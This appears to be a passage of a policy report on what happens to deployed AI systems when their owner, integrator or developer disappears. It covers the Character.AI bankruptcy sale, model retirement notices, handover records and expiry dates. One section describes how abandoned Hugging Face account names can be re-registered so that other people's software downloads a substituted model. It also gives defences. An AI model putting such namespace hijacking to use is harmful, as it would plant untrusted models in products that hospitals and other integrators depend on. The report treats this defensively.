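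Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December with a bid worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business* (2026). According to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer will get the brand, the website and apps, the AI models, and user data, so that people can continue their chats. It won't get the accounts of users under 18 or the data associated with them. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for its license and some legal claims. The court still had to approve both sales at a hearing on December 7 and 8, and the company expected to complete them around December 31.

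Leaving out the minors' accounts meets one of the states' main demands, but accounts of children who registered as adults may still transfer. Jones points out that deleting chats doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them. The exclusion could also make monitoring harder, because the new owner may lose the best examples of how the chatbots failed with children. Character.AI could reduce that problem by writing up the known failures without handing over the chats.

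### Who had to monitor at each stage

| Stage | Who runs the app | Who would check it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the staff left for Disney | Character.AI | A company of 86 employees |
| From the bankruptcy filing to the end of the sale | Character.AI, under court supervision | Six safety employees at first, probably fewer later |
| After the sale, if the court approves it | Smirks and Pangs | Not publicly known |
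| If the sales of the app fall through | Nobody, once the app closes | Nobody, though somebody must still look after the data and models |

The legal duties didn't end in October. Federal law requires a bankrupt company that stays in business to obey state law like any other owner. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires their operators to keep a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. That duty therefore stays with Character.AI until the sale closes and then applies to the buyer, even if their contract doesn't mention it.

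Whether the company could carry out that duty is much less certain. Most of its employees had moved to a new employer a month before it named a bidder for the app, so they had nobody to hand their work to. The company had about $59.4 million in the bank, so money wasn't the immediate problem. A privacy ombudsman, appointed on November 18, could advise the judge on selling the data, but the role didn't include checking what the chatbots told people that week.

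The release from liability weakens the incentives too. If the court grants it, someone harmed in November could claim only against what is left of the old company, which no longer needs to protect its reputation. The buyer would also have less reason to study old complaints, though it would be responsible if the same fault continued after the sale.

A bankruptcy sale can produce better promises. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt, a buyer led by its founder and former chief executive pledged extra privacy protections. Seventeen states and the District of Columbia then approved the $305 million sale, though others objected, according to Privacy Daily's *Nearly 20 States Bless 23andMe Sale After New Buyer Announced* (2025). Character.AI described its buyer as committed to high safety standards but didn't mention the nine conditions when it announced the result. The judge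 could still add some of them to the order approving the sale, but the November contract allowed the buyer to refuse obligations it hadn't agreed to.

### Account names that anyone could take over

A developer can also disappear without a court case, by deleting its account on a public model repository such as Hugging Face. Many companies build products on models from these repositories, where a model's address combines the account name with the model name. In September 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that some developers had deleted their accounts while other people's software was still downloading models from the old addresses. Somebody else could register an abandoned account name and publish a different model at the same address, and the software would download it in place of the original.

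The researchers showed that this could affect models offered through Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms, and they found many open-source projects that relied on addresses others could take over. After they reported the problem, Google began scanning for abandoned models every day. Their work was a demonstration, so it can't show how often criminals have done the same.

An integrator can protect itself by keeping its own copy of a model or by setting its software to use one exact version. Both are simple, but someone has to know that the product depends on an outside account. The person who chose the model may have left years earlier, and nobody would have had a reason to check, because the product would have worked normally until someone else took the account's name.

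### When the developer retires a model

Even if the owner stays, the provider can retire the model she tested. How much notice she gets depends on where the integrator buys access. In 2025 Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice on its own service, while Amazon promised at least six months for models on its cloud platform. Microsoft gave at least 60 days for finished models and 30 for previews. The retirement date Google listed for a stable model was usually about a year after its release.

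The notice OpenAI gave before withdrawing models varied. Companies using the GPT-4.5 preview through the API had three months to switch. ChatGPT users lost GPT-4o the day GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and OpenAI restored it for paying users after complaints. OpenAI gave two weeks' notice before removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

Sixty days' notice is short for a hospital. Physicians at the Dutch hospital tried their drafting assistant for three months before launch, so repeating that trial would take a month longer than the notice period. If the cloud platform and the integrator each took two weeks to pass the notice on, the hospital would have only 32 days.

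A smaller trial might be enough, but some work is hard to avoid. A new model may respond differently to the old prompts, so clinicians should compare drafts from both models on recent messages. The integrator should check that the new model still reads medication lists correctly, mentions side effects in short replies, and resists attempts to extract other patients' data. The owner also needs new baselines for her monitoring, because doctors may rewrite a different share of the new model's drafts.

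The hospital has to compare the old and new models before the retirement date, because afterward it can't run the old one to find out whether a fault is new. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but it did not promise to keep offering those models to customers.

Many deployments won't have an owner when the retirement notice arrives. In 2025 Microsoft let customers choose in advance whether, if they did nothing, a deployment would move to a newer version automatically or stop working when the old one retired. Stopping is the safer choice for a drafting assistant without an owner, because doctors go back to writing their own replies and somebody will soon ask why the assistant stopped. An automatic update would give patients drafts from a model that nobody at the hospital has tested.

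### Handing over more than the files

The British government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) recommends that an organization transferring a model or its training data, or decommissioning a system, involve the people responsible for the data and dispose of it securely. This would help keep a failed integrator from leaving patients' messages on a forgotten server. But the recommendation concerns security, so an integrator could follow it without telling the buyer which faults to watch for. Disposal can also destroy evidence. If the integrator wipes its logs when it closes, a patient who was harmed the month before may have no way to show what the model wrote.

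A handover record would fill some of this gap. British financial firms already have to take reasonable steps to give a new senior manager the information she would expect to need. For the drafting assistant, the record could list the model and prompt versions, known faults, questions the integrator hasn't answered, the test messages, and the model's retirement date. It should also explain how to turn the drafts off, and the new owner could try this in her first week to check that she has the authority.

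The person responsible for a model should keep an up-to-date record for their successor, because people who resign or lose their jobs suddenly may not have time to write one. According to Jones, Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it kept records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. A similar record of past safety failures would be more useful to whoever monitors the chatbots next.

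### Expiry dates and wind-down funds

A handover record doesn't help if nobody notices that the owner has gone. The hospital could give each deployment an expiry date, after which it stops unless a current owner renews it. If owners leave at random times and nobody replaces them, yearly renewals would let a deployment run without an owner for six months on average and a year at most. Renewing every three months would reduce the average to about six weeks, but with 40 AI tools and two hours per renewal, it would take 320 hours a year instead of 80.

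Owners may start renewing out of habit. The hospital could require evidence with each renewal, such as the results from the latest sample of drafts, which an owner who has stopped checking won't have.

Shutting a system off on a fixed date can also cause harm. In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson's software cut off mobile data for millions of O2 customers in Britain. A sepsis alert that switched itself off overnight could be worse. For such systems, a missed renewal should trigger repeated warnings and then pass the renewal decision to a named executive, with the alert left on in the meantime.

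Expiry dates deal with an owner who leaves, but when a supplier closes, the whole service may shut down. In December 2024 the startup Embodied told families that it was closing and that Moxie, its $799 companion robot for children, would probably stop working because it depended on the company's cloud service. Under the EU's AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems will take on some of the provider's duties if the provider can't be reached, but they will have to do so without the provider's engineers.

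Money set aside in advance could keep those engineers working for a while. American coal companies have long had to post a bond before mining to cover the cost of restoring the land, because a bankrupt company may be unable to pay later. In an earlier example, an integrator paid two people a total of $300,000 a year to investigate faults. Keeping them for six months after the company fails would cost $150,000, or $3,000 for each of 50 hospitals. A trustee would have to hold the money so that the integrator's other creditors couldn't claim it.

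Character.AI's experience suggests that the fund should pay people specifically to stay, since $59.4 million in the bank didn't stop most of its staff from leaving. The fund should also cover access to the underlying model, because the two employees couldn't test or repair much without it. Even then, the fund would only give the hospitals time to find another supplier or go back to writing their own replies.

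A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers is partly protected, since its copy keeps working after the developer stops supporting it or closes. But no retirement notice will prompt the hospital to test the model again, and after a drug's warnings change, the model may keep drafting replies based on the old ones. The hospital therefore needs to set its own expiry date for the model.
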